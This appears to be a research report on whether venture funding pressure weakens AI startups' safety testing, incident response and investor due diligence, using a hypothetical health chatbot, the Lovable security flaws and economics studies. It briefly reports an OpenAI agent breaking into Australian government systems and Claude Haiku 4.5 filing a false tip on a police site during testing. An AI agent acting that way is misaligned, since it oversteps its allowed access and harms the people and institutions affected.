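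*Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. In written answers, people at mid-sized companies and in government described firmer ethical frameworks than people at smaller or less structured organisations. These answers don't show how much testing the organisations do, because people can know ethical principles without ever having run a test, and a framework may go unused.

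| Study | Sample | Safety or quality? | Small companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 20 interviews and a survey covering 86 agents in use or in pilots, 2025 | Mostly quality, some security | Included, but the main results do not separate them |
| Staufer and colleagues | 30 leading agents, end of 2025 | Safety, but only what developers publish | Mostly absent, since agents had to be popular or come from a major developer |
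| Baldwin and colleagues | 414 people, 2024 | Knowledge of ethics and self-reported practice | Less robust frameworks than at mid-sized companies |

None of these studies measures how many small companies test for serious harm before release. A researcher could find out fairly easily by asking 200 seed-stage companies for the date and results of their last safety test. Founders might refuse to disclose the results, but the percentage who could name a date would still be informative.

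### A bad update on a Friday evening

Incident handling is harder to study than testing because companies rarely describe their incidents voluntarily. But we can still work out what a five-person company would need to handle one.

Suppose Tansy's chatbot has 10,000 conversations a month, 50 of them medical emergencies. Tansy's supplier updates the model on a Friday evening, and the share of emergencies that the chatbot mishandles rises from the 2% in the earlier example to 6%. In most of the mishandled cases, it tells people with chest pain to rest.

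Complaints are a poor way to notice rare harms, especially when the people harmed may be in no state to write in. In Tansy's case, the number of dangerous answers has risen from one a month to three. If one affected user in ten complains, Tansy will wait more than three months on average for the first complaint, and by then about ten people will have had a dangerous answer.

Tansy's saved test messages would do much better. If the software sends the chatbot 150 emergency messages every night and a second model grades the replies, the number of failures should rise from about three to about nine. An alarm set at seven failures would have about an 80% chance of going off on the first night. It would also give a false alarm about one night in 30, which a small team can tolerate. The calculation assumes that the grader makes no errors and that each reply varies independently, so the real alarm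 would be somewhat less reliable.

Outsiders may notice a problem before the startup does. Journalists, for example, found some of Character.AI's most dangerous characters. A startup therefore needs a public address for reports and someone to read them. A 40-hour working week covers 24% of the hours in a week, so about three in four reports will arrive when nobody is at work. If Tansy's three engineers take turns, each will be on call for 17 or 18 weeks a year, which is tiring but possible.

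Next, someone has to stop the harm, preferably without switching off the whole product. A narrow switch could make the chatbot answer any message about chest pain with a fixed instruction to call an ambulance. If 2% of conversations mention such symptoms, about seven people a day would see the fixed message. Without that switch, Tansy would have to take the product down for more than 300 people a day, and the gap would show on the growth chart it sends to investors. An engineer who has to phone a founder for permission may well be told to wait until Monday. It seems better to let any of the five use the narrow switch without asking, and to require a founder and a clinician to agree before anyone turns the feature back on.

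Tansy then has to tell the affected users. If there are only a handful, it could phone each of them, provided it kept the conversations and has their numbers. The message is awkward to write because it admits a fault. At a company of five, the writer is usually the chief executive, who may be raising money at the time, whereas at a large company the person who warns users would rarely be the one negotiating with investors. Tansy could reduce this conflict of interest by drafting the message in advance and setting a deadline for sending it, say within a day.

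Finally, the team has to repair the fault and record what happened. The quickest repair is to go back to the supplier's previous model, if the supplier still offers it. A half-page record would be enough, though most of the companies in Hopkins and Booth's study kept less than that.

### Lovable and the open databases

Lovable, a Stockholm startup, lets people build web applications by describing them in ordinary language. Its 2025 security flaw is an example of several of these steps going wrong at a company growing extremely fast.

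In March 2025, Matt Palmer of Replit, a competitor of Lovable, found that he could read the user records of a site built with Lovable. Such sites usually kept their data with an outside database service. Rules in the database were supposed to limit which records each visitor could see, but on this site they did not work. Palmer and a colleague then scanned 1,645 applications built with Lovable and found the same kind of flaw in 170, or about 10%. The exposed data included names, email addresses and secret keys for other services.

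Palmer reported the flaw to Lovable on March 21. About a month later, Lovable released a security scanner for its customers. By Palmer's account, it checked whether a database had access rules but not whether the rules worked. A team in a hurry could easily make this mistake, and it is harmful because a customer who passes the scan will stop looking for problems. Palmer published the flaw on May 29, ten weeks after first reporting it.

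Lovable said publicly that its security was not yet where it wanted it to be. It also disputed the entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own application. This is partly fair, since customers do control their databases, but many people use Lovable because they cannot program, and they are not equipped to check database rules.

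The dispute also shows how hard it can be to say who should warn users. The exposed data belonged to people who used applications built by Lovable's customers. Lovable could identify the applications but had no relationship with their users. The applications' makers had one, but many presumably did not know anything was wrong. Users would therefore be warned only if Lovable told the makers and the makers passed the warning on.

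Lovable raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.8 billion in July 2025, seven weeks after Palmer published the flaw, which evidently did not deter investors. In February 2026, a researcher reported 16 flaws in a single application hosted by Lovable and said that they exposed the data of more than 18,000 people. In April 2026, users discovered that strangers could read the chat histories of projects marked as public. Lovable first said that its explanation of "public" had been unclear, then that it had accidentally reopened access to the chats during a change in February. Researchers had already reported the problem through Lovable's official channel, but reviewers closed the reports because they thought the behaviour was intended. Lovable missed the fault even though it had money, security staff and a public address for reports by then.

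These were all security failures that an outsider with some skill could find by probing. Nobody can scan 1,645 health chatbots for bad advice in the same way, so faults like Tansy's would probably stay hidden longer.

### Yara AI closes

Joe Braidwood, a technology executive, and Richard Stott, a clinical psychologist, built a therapy chatbot called Yara AI. They had less than $1 million in funding and a few thousand users. In November 2025 Braidwood announced they had shut it down. He wrote that AI can help with everyday stress or poor sleep but becomes dangerous when someone in crisis turns to it. He told *Fortune* that language models were bad at noticing small signs that build up over time, which a human therapist would look for.

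Detecting a user's gradual decline is a problem of monitoring as much as of testing. A test message can check how a chatbot answers one alarming sentence, but it can't easily check whether the chatbot detects that someone has slept a little worse and seen fewer friends every week for two months. To test for this, a small company would need long, realistic histories of people getting worse, and clinicians to judge when each person needed help.

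Yara had financial and legal problems as well as safety concerns. It had run out of money in July, and in August Illinois banned AI therapy, which made it harder to raise more. The company might have closed anyway, and we have only Braidwood's own account of its motives. But he also said that an investor had shown interest and that he did not feel able to pitch while he had these doubts. Theories of fundraising pressure predict that a founder with no cash left will carry on, because he has little to lose. Braidwood's decision does not refute them, because founders who carry on in the same position seldom give interviews about it.

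It is also unclear whether closing Yara made anyone safer. Its users can turn to a general-purpose chatbot that no psychologist helped to design. If Yara handled crises badly but better than the alternatives, closing it may have done some harm. The founders could not afford the kind of testing needed to find out how Yara compared.

### What has become cheaper

AI tools have made some of this work cheaper, and the clearest examples are in security. For *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar*, Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) spoke to founders in September 2026. Erik Bernhardsson of Modal, which sells computing infrastructure for AI, said his company was using AI models to partly replace expensive outside security consultants. Jean-Denis Greze of Town, an AI assistant startup, said continuous security monitoring used to be too expensive to be worth doing but now is worthwhile. These are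 a few founders' impressions, without figures, but such tools could plausibly have found Lovable's broken database rules.

Reading conversations has become cheaper too. Suppose 20 of Tansy's 10,000 monthly conversations contain a dangerous answer. At two minutes each, a clinician would need 333 hours to read them all, at a cost of $50,000. If a second model screens them first, catching 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagging 2% of the others, the clinician has about 216 to read, which takes around seven hours and costs $1,080.

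The grader would miss four dangerous conversations, however. If the clinician also read 100 of the unflagged conversations at random, they would have about a 4% chance of finding any of the four. If the grader runs on the same model as the chatbot, it may also share the chatbot's mistakes and give good marks to an answer that recommends rest for chest pain. A team should first test the grader on a few hundred answers that a clinician has already marked.

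Models can also write test messages. An engineer can ask for 200 ways a frightened person might describe chest pain and get them in minutes, which gives the tests some of the variety that hand-picked examples lack. The clinician still has to decide what a good answer contains. That work costs as much per hour as it did before, as does phoning a user to correct wrong advice.

The same tools also help attackers. Bernhardsson said that someone can now exploit a weakness in a system within a few hours. In Lovable's case, ten weeks passed between Palmer's first report of the flaw and his publication of it. A startup that took that long to deal with a flaw today would be relying on nobody else finding it.

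## Is funding pressure the cause, or is it size, youth or the technology?

Most AI startups are small, young, short of money and dependent on a technology that nobody can fully predict. Any of these could explain why they test too little or respond slowly when something goes wrong. If funding pressure is the main cause, investors could improve safety by changing how they fund startups and what they ask of them, but such changes would do little if the cause is inexperience or the models themselves.

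### What collected failures leave out

Character.AI, Nate and Lovable all raised venture capital, but so do most startups that anyone writes about. Imagine 1,000 AI startups, of which 900 live on venture capital and 100 on their customers' money. If 5% of each group has a serious failure, 45 of the 50 failures happen at venture-backed companies. If venture capital doubles the risk to 10%, 90 of the 95 failures do. A journalist who collected ten failures would expect about nine from venture-backed companies in either case, so the collection could hardly show whether venture capital matters. Finding out would also require a count of the startups that did not fail, which nobody has.

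Well-funded companies also get more publicity. Character.AI and Nate had both raised large sums, and reporters and prosecutors take more interest in companies with many users or angry investors. We can therefore learn little from the well-known cases about startups with one month of runway left.

Careful startups that fail usually leave no record. If a company spends two extra months on testing, misses its chance to raise money and closes, there is no lawsuit and probably no article. Researchers could therefore miss an important effect of funding. Suppose 100 careful and 100 careless startups seek a Series A, and 30 of the careful ones and 40 of the careless ones get it. The careful share falls from 50% to 43%. Funding has made the surviving companies less careful on average, even though no founder cut any tests, and interviews with the survivors would not reveal this. The careful share could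 instead rise if careless companies collapse sooner.

### The survey of 225 startups

The best-known survey is *Ethical AI Development* by Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022). Between January and March 2021, they contacted 3,790 AI startups worldwide, most of them from the company database Crunchbase, and 225 (6%) replied. The average company was about four years old and had 36 employees. Almost 80% of the replies came from the United States, Canada and Europe.

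In the survey, 58% of companies said they had "a set of ethical AI principles". These companies also reported whether they had ever made sacrifices to follow them. The detailed results cover 160 startups, 93 of them with principles. Because of their principles, 37 of the 93 had turned down business, 33 had stopped using some training data, and 10 had dismissed an employee. More than half had done at least one of these.

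In their abstract, Bessen and colleagues say that startups with earlier funding from institutional investors, beyond the seed stage, were more likely to have principles. Their detailed results support this only in a narrow sense. Taken alone, a Series A or later round went with a 25-point *lower* chance of having principles, and having raised any money before 2020 made no clear difference. The positive result appears only when they combine the two measures:

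| Funding history | Chance of having principles, compared with the first group |
|---|---|
| Neither | – |
| Money raised before 2020 only | 47 points lower |
| Series A or later only | 6 points lower (could easily be zero) |
| Both | 17 points lower |

Startups with both kinds of funding do better than those with early money only, but worse than those with neither. The estimate also depends on very few companies, since only about 18 of the 160 (11%) had raised a Series A or later. *Ethics and AI Startups*, an earlier summary by Bessen, Impink and colleagues, reported that prior funding did not appear to be related to having principles. The abstract of the conference version, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), does not mention funding. It seems safest to conclude that the survey found no reliable link.

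The evidence for other links was much stronger. Startups that shared data with another technology firm were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles, and those with experience complying with the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, were 24 points more likely. Size may matter too, since about 75% of companies with more than 50 employees had principles, compared with 60% of smaller ones.

One result hints that money helps. Startups that had raised money before 2020 were 12.5 percentage points more likely to have turned down business on principle, perhaps because a company with cash in the bank can afford to lose a customer. But the result is only borderline significant, and funding had no clear effect on dropping data or dismissing staff.

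None of this is direct evidence about safety testing. The ethics questions covered principles, diversity in data and hiring, bias training and expert advice, but not whether anyone had tested the product for serious harm or monitored it after release.

### Do investors improve startups or pick better ones?

Even a strong link between funding and good safety practice could mean either that money pays for better practice or that investors choose companies that were already well run.

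A follow-up survey gives some support to the second. Impink (2024), in *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development*, surveyed 4,593 startups and received 376 replies. Having principles was unrelated to later funding, but startups that had taken action, such as dropping data or turning down business, went on to raise more. Investors may have recognised good management, or the startups that turned down a customer may have had many others, which appealed to investors.

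Some investors seem to choose companies partly for their values. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) studies public benefit corporations, a Delaware legal form that lets a company pursue social goals alongside profit. These companies raise venture capital at twice the rate of ordinary ones. Venture firms invest more in them after raising funds with a social purpose, and less after states pass rules that discourage such investing. The state rules are useful evidence because they change what investors want without changing the startups' products. But a legal form, like a set of principles, doesn't prove that a product is safe.

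To separate the two explanations, researchers need to follow the same company through good and bad years. Nobody has done this for AI startups, but economists have done it for airlines and factories.

### Airlines, factories and money

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tested whether an airline's profits in one year predicted its accidents in the next, using data on 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. The analysis controlled for differences such as flight length, foreign routes and Alaskan weather, and for industry-wide changes in safety over time. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with a typical accident rate in the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

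Rose also compared each airline only with itself over time, to remove lasting differences in management that might affect both profits and crashes. The link between the two became stronger, which makes it hard to attribute simply to some airlines having better managers. A change of managers could still affect both.

Profits seemed to matter most at the smaller airlines, where the same rise in margin went with roughly 14% to 19% fewer accidents. At the largest there was no clear link. (The estimates are too imprecise to be sure that the groups really differ, and even the "small" airlines were big compared with a commuter carrier.)

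Rose also looked at incidents, meaning hazardous events that did not end in serious harm. Small airlines reported 4% to 8% fewer incidents for each extra percentage point of profit margin. Large airlines reported more as their profits rose, possibly because careful companies report a larger share of their incidents. Comparing AI startups by their published incidents has the same problem, since a company that keeps no records can't report the incidents it has.

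Experience may also affect safety, so youth, rather than funding pressure, could be the cause. Rose found that an additional 2.5 billion miles of flying was associated with 63% fewer reported incidents, but found no clear effect of experience on total accidents.

Money also affects less serious failures. Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, studied airlines' mishandled baggage and punctuality, and allowed for the possibility that poor service causes financial trouble. When airlines were in financial distress, they mishandled more bags and arrived late more often. Bankruptcy affected quality differently from distress, so companies with money problems shouldn't all be treated as the same.

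The best evidence that a lack of money causes harm comes from *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016). Cohn and Wardlaw matched government injury records from about 25,000 American workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with the finances of the 2,251 companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, its injury rate was 5.6% higher the following year. Injuries did not predict later debt, so they probably did not cause the debt.

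Cohn and Wardlaw then looked for events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004, a temporary tax cut let American companies bring foreign profits home at a rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In 2007 and 2008, a credit crisis hurt companies that happened to have loans falling due. In the 2000s, rising oil prices gave oil companies more cash to spend on their other businesses. In all three cases, injuries fell when companies gained cash or rose when they lost it. For a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow, injuries changed by 8.4% to 11.9%.

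Each test has weaknesses. Injury trends at the two groups of workplaces already differed before the credit crisis, and the oil test depends on only 19 oil companies. But the three events affected largely different companies, so one hidden factor is unlikely to explain all the results.

### How much of this applies to software?

A factory improves safety partly by buying machines, while Tansy's first set of tests would mostly take an engineer's time. A shortage of cash should therefore matter less for Tansy than for a factory, and a shortage of time should matter more. Startups also carry little debt and nearly all lose money, so runway would be a better measure of the pressure they are under than debt or profit.

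The effect may also be stronger in software, for two reasons. First, airlines have to meet minimum safety standards whatever their profits. Rose suggests that smaller airlines may have had more freedom to choose how much to spend on safety, and a five-person AI startup often has more freedom still. Second, employers pay for at least some of the harm they cause. Cohn and Wardlaw found that company value was 6.1% lower for each standard-deviation increase in injury rates, probably in part because workers demand higher pay for dangerous jobs. Users of a free chatbot cannot make its developer pay in this way, and may never learn that its advice was dangerous.

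Still, suppose the effect is about the same size, and a bad year for Tansy's finances raises its rate of dangerous answers by 10%. Tansy usually gives one dangerous answer a month, so this would add one every ten months. The supplier's bad update in the earlier example added two every month. So funding pressure could cause harm and still matter much less than the technology. Its larger effect might be on whether Tansy had built the alarm that would catch the bad update.

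### Two rich companies that were slow to warn people

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the richest AI companies, each took almost three months to tell the people affected by an incident. This suggests that a lack of money is not the main reason for slow incident handling.

On June 18 an OpenAI agent broke into Australian government systems, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), it reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI notified the government on September 10, 84 days after the break-in. The prime minister said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, IT Pro).

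Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives a timeline based on press reports and OpenAI's own account. OpenAI found the breach in mid-August, about eight weeks after it happened, while reviewing older training and testing activity. It took almost four more weeks to send a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating first and should have shared its early findings sooner. The Australian agency read the email the next day but didn't ask OpenAI for details until September 22, a delay that venture capital cannot explain.

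The other incident began on July 18, when Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days later (CBS News, 2026).

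These two cases show that money alone does not guarantee a quick warning, but not that rich companies are as bad as poor ones. Large AI companies run far more agents than startups do, so they have more chances to fail, and they have people who search old records for problems. If an agent at a five-person company had sent the false tip, the company might never have found out. Both incidents also happened during the companies' own training or testing, not while a customer was using a finished product.

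OpenAI and Anthropic cannot stand in for companies without funding pressure either. They have plenty of cash, but they raise enormous sums and compete to release the best model.

### Lack of cash and pressure to grow

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of having more cash from the effect of pressure to produce more. It combines about three decades of prices for 16 metals with injuries and inspection results at individual American metal mines. When the price of a mine's metal rises, the mine has more money for safety equipment, but each hour spent on training or repairs also costs more in lost production.

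The second effect was stronger. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15% and violations of safety rules rose by 0.13%. Total working hours also rose by 0.33%, but longer hours and newer workers did not fully explain the increase in injuries.

Charles and colleagues then looked at mines whose owner had another mine producing a different metal. When the price of that other metal rose, the injury rate at the first mine fell. The price rise gave the owner more cash to share between the mines, but no new reason to speed up production at the first.

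Startups are in a similar position. A grant or a tax refund gives Tansy cash without giving it a reason to rush. A surge of new users gives it a strong reason to rush, even if revenue rises too. A Series A brings both cash and a reason to rush, because it pays for more staff and raises the revenue that the next investors will expect. If the money added ten hours of safety work a week and the new targets took away ten, a comparison of startups before and after the round would show no effect, because the two effects would cancel out.

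Targets may harm safety most when a company is close to meeting them. Madsen's study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, as summarized by BYU, found that airlines were safest when their profits were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% gap between an airline's results and its goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Charles and colleagues also cite work by Caskey and Ozel, who found more injuries at companies under pressure to meet earnings expectations.

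If startups behave the same way, a company with $1.8 million in annual recurring revenue, whose investors want $2 million, is more likely to skip a test than one with $500,000 or $5 million. This doesn't fit the judgment-proof argument very well, since that argument predicts that the company with the least to lose will take the least care.

Investors can also create cost pressure directly. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety worsened when lenders gained influence over companies that had broken the terms of their loans, because the lenders pushed for cost cuts. The comparison is loose, since venture investors usually push for growth instead, but the finding suggests that closer supervision by investors does not always make practice safer.

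### A study that could tell the explanations apart

An accelerator could run an experiment with 200 applied AI startups. It would randomly give half of them an unconditional grant worth three months of spending. In a second random draw from all 200, it would promise half that their growth over the next six months would not affect whether it invested in them again. About 50 companies would get both the grant and the promise, 50 only the grant, 50 only the promise, and 50 neither.

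The researchers would open ordinary accounts under names the founders didn't know and send each product the same kinds of risky messages every month. The secrecy matters because Nate allegedly gave investors' test orders special treatment. When they found a real fault, the researchers would report it to the company's public address and time the response. They would also check the dates on the company's test files, which are more reliable than a founder's memory. All the founders would have to agree to this in advance.

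| Main cause | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Lack of cash | Companies with the grant test more, with or without the promise |
| Pressure to grow | Companies with the promise test more, and the grant alone does little |
| Small size | Testing improves mainly at companies that hire more people |
| Youth | All four groups improve at a similar pace as they gain experience |
| The technology | Failures depend mostly on the model and the task, whatever the group |
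| Investors choosing well-run companies | Companies that later raise money were already testing more at the start |

There could be more than one cause. Size and youth would be harder to judge than the first two causes, because the accelerator cannot assign them at random. The promise would only partly remove the pressure to grow, since other investors would still look at growth, so the experiment would probably understate the effect of that pressure.

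If 40% of startups without the grant had run a safety test in the past three months, and the grant raised this to 60%, a study of 200 companies would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Differences in harm to people would be much harder to detect. The researchers would need about 80,000 test messages in each half of the sample to tell a failure rate of 2% from one of 2.2%, even if the companies were otherwise identical.

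The experiment would also be expensive. At Tansy's rate of spending, 100 three-month grants would cost $50 million, and 100 one-month grants would cost about $17 million.

A cheaper study could copy Cohn and Wardlaw's test of companies whose loans fell due in the credit crisis. Researchers could use the fall in seed funding in early 2026 and compare startups whose cash was due to run out that spring with similar ones that had raised money the previous autumn, using dated test files from before and after the fall. They would need to repeat the comparison in a normal year, because startups about to run out of cash differ from others anyway. A funding slump both leaves founders with less cash and lets investors demand more growth, and this study could not separate the effects of those two pressures.

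## Do investors check for safety before they invest?

Investors have the most influence over a startup just before they invest, when the founders need the money and might still not get it. At a seed round, the checks investors make at this point, known as due diligence, mostly cover the founders, the market and the company's ownership. Investors can complete these checks without learning whether the product is dangerous.

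### What an early-stage investor looks at

Aran and Packin describe two stages. In the first, investors interview the founders, read their business plan and do some of their own research on the team, the technology and the market size. If they still like the company, they offer a term sheet, a short and mostly non-binding document that sets out the main conditions of the investment. In the second, more thorough stage, the lead investor sends a list of requests, the company puts the documents in a shared online folder called a data room, and lawyers and other outside specialists review them and ask questions.

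In the second stage of early rounds, investors check who owns the company, including any debts, voting rights and agreements (such as SAFEs) that will later turn into shares. They also check whether the founders and key employees have contracts and shares that give them a reason to stay, and whether the company has the intellectual property it needs, including ownership of its code and any necessary patents and licences. At Tansy, a lawyer would check that the contractor who wrote the booking tool had signed over the rights to it. Investors usually wait until later rounds to look closely at the product, including whether the tool sometimes cancels the wrong appointment, and at customer contracts and possible legal claims.

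This order makes sense for the investor. If a former co-founder turns out to own a third of Tansy, the investor has a problem no matter how good its chatbot is.

*How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) is the usual benchmark for how much checking investors do before they invest. The survey covered 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms between November 2015 and March 2016. An average deal involved 118 hours of due diligence and ten reference calls, and took 83 days to close. Early-stage investors did less.

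| Investors | Hours of due diligence | Days to close | Reference calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 118 | 83 | 10 |
| Seed and early-stage only | 81 | 73 | 8 |
| Mid- and late-stage only | 184 | 106 | 13 |
| Software and IT specialists | 76 | 59 | 10 |
| Healthcare specialists | 120 | 98 | 11 |

Tansy could raise money from healthcare or software investors, and the choice might affect how closely anyone examines its chatbot. Healthcare investors spent over 50% more hours vetting companies than software investors did, and 34% of them ranked the product as the most important factor in choosing a company, compared with 12% of software investors. Among early-stage investors, 53% ranked the team first, and 48% said they often made investment decisions on gut feeling.

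The survey over-represents successful firms, and the respondents estimated their own hours. Gompers and colleagues did not ask how the hours were divided between subjects, so we do not know how many of the 81 were spent on anything like safety. That total leaves little time for it, since one week of product testing would take up half of the hours.

### Checks in a hurry

Aran and Packin think these figures describe a more careful period. They argue that investors do less due diligence in a boom, because a slow investor may lose the deal to a faster one and get a reputation among founders for being difficult. By their account, investors in the hot market of the early 2020s made fewer reference calls or none, and increasingly skipped background checks. The share of venture deals that required a formal legal opinion fell from about three-quarters to about half in three years.

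Investors in a hurry can also rely on each other. Aran and Packin call this "proxy due diligence", treating the presence of reputable investors as a substitute for one's own checks. The term comes from Bill Gurley, a well-known venture capitalist who warned against the practice in 2016. If, for example, each investor's review has a 30% chance of missing a serious fault, the chance that five independent reviews all miss it is about 0.2%. If four of the investors rely on the first one's review instead, the chance is still 30%, but the funding announcement lists the same five names.

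Aran and Packin's main example is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that raised more than $2 billion and collapsed in 2022. It lacked proper bookkeeping and adequate controls over customers' money. Sequoia invested $214 million after what it called a "rigorous diligence process", and Tiger Global invested $38 million after hiring the consultancy Bain & Co. to investigate the company. So a check by a paid outsider can fail too if it concentrates on how large the market might become. Aran and Packin say that investors like to ask founders about their vision, because this improves the relationship, but are reluctant to press them on finances or governance. I expect investors would also be reluctant to press founders with questions about chest pain, though Aran and Packin do not discuss product safety.

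FTX was a late-stage financial company, so it is weak evidence about a seed-stage chatbot startup. *Due Diligence and the Allocation of Venture Capital* (Fu and Taylor, 2024) offers better evidence that competition shortens checks. It used anonymous location data from mobile phones to estimate how long investors and startup employees spent at each other's offices before about 22,000 American deals between 2018 and 2023. Investing firms spent 13% fewer hours on a startup when twice as many other investors were meeting it, and 22% fewer when they had done twice as many recent deals per employee.

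If the first pattern holds for larger changes, a startup that meets 16 other investors gets about a third less attention from its eventual backer than one that meets two. A popular company at a demo day could easily meet that many. The phone data don't include video calls or work done at a desk, but Fu and Taylor found the same pattern when they compared deals from the same period, so the move to video during the pandemic doesn't explain it. In interviews with Gompers and colleagues, by contrast, venture capitalists mostly said market cycles had only a modest effect on their decisions.

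Neither dataset covers the AI boom. The most direct evidence on how fast investors are moving in the boom comes from Walker (2026), who wrote in *Parts of VC Are in a Clear AI Hype Cycle Right Now* that they were signing some seed deals "in hours, not days or weeks". He was describing roughly the top 5% of seed rounds and thought the median part of the market was more grounded. A few hours is not enough time to call eight references and read a data room, so investors in these deals are relying on the founders' reputation, other investors, or luck.

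Investors may be in less of a hurry in the rest of the market. Dominguez (2026) reports in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* that AI companies took 82.7% of the money in American venture deals in the first nine months of 2026, while the number of deals worldwide fell by 23%. Chittum (2026) reports the same split at the next stage in *Series A funding has skyrocketed in 2026. Founders aren't getting more chances*. Fu and Taylor measure how hot the overall market is by the number of deals, not the money. By that measure, 2026 is a cool year despite a few very hot companies, so investors should have more time to examine an ordinary startup. Tansy's $3 million round is smaller than the median, so the company would probably get something closer to the traditional checks.

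Investors who take longer to evaluate a startup do not necessarily ask more about safety. According to CRV's *AI Startup Funding*, investors now bluntly ask whether a company would still have a reason to exist if OpenAI or Anthropic released a model ten times better tomorrow. The question is sensible, but a founder can answer it well without having done any safety testing.

### What investors say about their own checks

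In 2021 Amnesty International examined 53 large venture firms and accelerators and found only one whose checks might meet the United Nations' standards on business and human rights. It found no evidence that 44 of them did any human rights checks.

Amnesty International's *Silicon Shadows* (2023), produced with the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, repeated an earlier review with two accelerators and the ten largest venture firms that had invested in generative AI. The twelve included Sequoia, a16z and Y Combinator. The researchers looked for a public commitment to responsible technology, a published policy, checks before investing, and help for companies afterwards. Three of the twelve had a public commitment. One said it checked for human rights issues before investing. One helped its companies with responsible technology, and two others were setting up such help.

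None of the twelve firms replied to the researchers' letters, so these scores are based on public documents, mostly the firms' websites. A firm could therefore have scored badly despite privately testing every product, or well because of a policy that nobody read. Amnesty International asked about human rights in general, which includes matters such as labour and surveillance that a test of medical answers would not cover.

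In a newer survey, Reframe Venture, a membership organisation for responsible investment, questioned 56 venture investors between September 2025 and February 2026 with ImpactVC and the Project Liberty Institute. *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, an ImpactAlpha article by Reframe's research lead, Oliver Nixon, reports that 73% believed companies with stronger responsible AI practices would do better financially. But only 14% rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risk as "good", and 27% thought it had enough in-house expertise. In contrast, 74% felt confident about environmental, social and governance issues generally. UK Private Capital's *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture* (2026) adds that fewer than half included responsible AI in their due diligence.

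These percentages represent very few people. The 14% is eight investors, and even in a random sample of this size the true figure could be anywhere from about 7% to 26%.

The sample was not random either. The partners distributed the survey within their own communities, and Reframe Venture's *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025) invited any venture investor to take it anonymously. At that point 50 people had responded and the organisers were hoping for 100. People who read a newsletter about responsible investment are more likely than most to think that responsibility pays, so the 73% is probably too high for the industry as a whole. The share who include the subject in their due diligence, already fewer than half, is probably too high as well.

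The bias in the 14% is harder to guess. Investors who have thought about AI risk may rate themselves lower because they have a better idea of what they are missing, while a firm that has never considered it might rate itself as good. Reframe Venture also offers training in the subject, so it has some interest in finding that investors need it. The term "responsible AI" covers privacy, fairness and much else besides safety.

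Most of these investors say that good practice makes money, but they don't check for it, partly because they lack the expertise. Nixon also mentions uncertainty about regulation. The belief is easy to express in a survey, but investors may not act on it when they are competing for a deal. Pressure from limited partners, the pension funds, endowments and other institutions whose money venture firms invest, might change that. About half of the investors surveyed expected the subject to come up the next time they raised a fund. Fehlinger (2026) says in *Pioneering VC Survey* that the researchers also interviewed 30 venture investors and limited partners, who could presumably say more than a ten-minute form allows.

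### Two tools for investors, tried on Tansy

Investors who want to check a startup for safety can now use a published framework. Radical Ventures, a Canadian venture firm that invests only in AI, released its Responsible AI for Startups framework in October 2023. *As AI funding booms, Radical Ventures launches new tool to help investors* (Hemmadi, 2023) describes it as a spreadsheet. The investor lists what could go wrong, scores each risk by likelihood and severity, and considers how the company could reduce it. *Underwriting Responsible AI* (Morris and Rosenberg) lists the three areas it covers as social and ethical impact, regulatory compliance, and technical risk.

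Three rows for Tansy might look like this. The risks, five-point scales and scores are invented, and the total is likelihood times consequences.

| Area | Risk | Likelihood | Consequences | Total | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical | Chatbot tells a user with chest pain to rest | 2 | 5 | 10 | Fixed emergency message, nightly tests |
| Regulatory | Regulator treats the chatbot as a medical device | 3 | 4 | 12 | Legal advice, general information only |
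| Technical | Supplier's update changes the answers | 5 | 3 | 15 | Repeat the tests after every update |

The table ranks a change of model above a possible death, partly because one of the worst effects the change could have is already listed in another row. The bigger problem is the first number in the chest pain row. If Tansy has never tested its emergency answers, nobody has a basis for choosing 2 over 4, and a 4 would move chest pain from the bottom of the table to the top. An investor who asks the founders to justify the 2 will quickly find out whether they have any test results, which may be more useful than the total.

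Investors also have to decide whose losses count as consequences. A run of wrong dosage answers could cause $50 million of harm, but a fund can lose only the $3 million it put into Tansy. The framework includes social impact, so its makers clearly want investors to consider the larger figure. But users judge severity themselves, and an investment committee might be thinking of the smaller one.

Morris and Rosenberg sensibly suggest using the results to make sure the company has enough money for the precautions it needs. For Tansy, this could mean adding $46,000 to the round for a first set of safety tests.

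Hemmadi reports that Radical had declined to invest in some startups because of safety risks, though he doesn't say how many. Andre Rojas of the Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute that helped with the framework, predicted that startups would use it more than investors would. He said venture firms would "try to come up with their own thing, just for a branding exercise".

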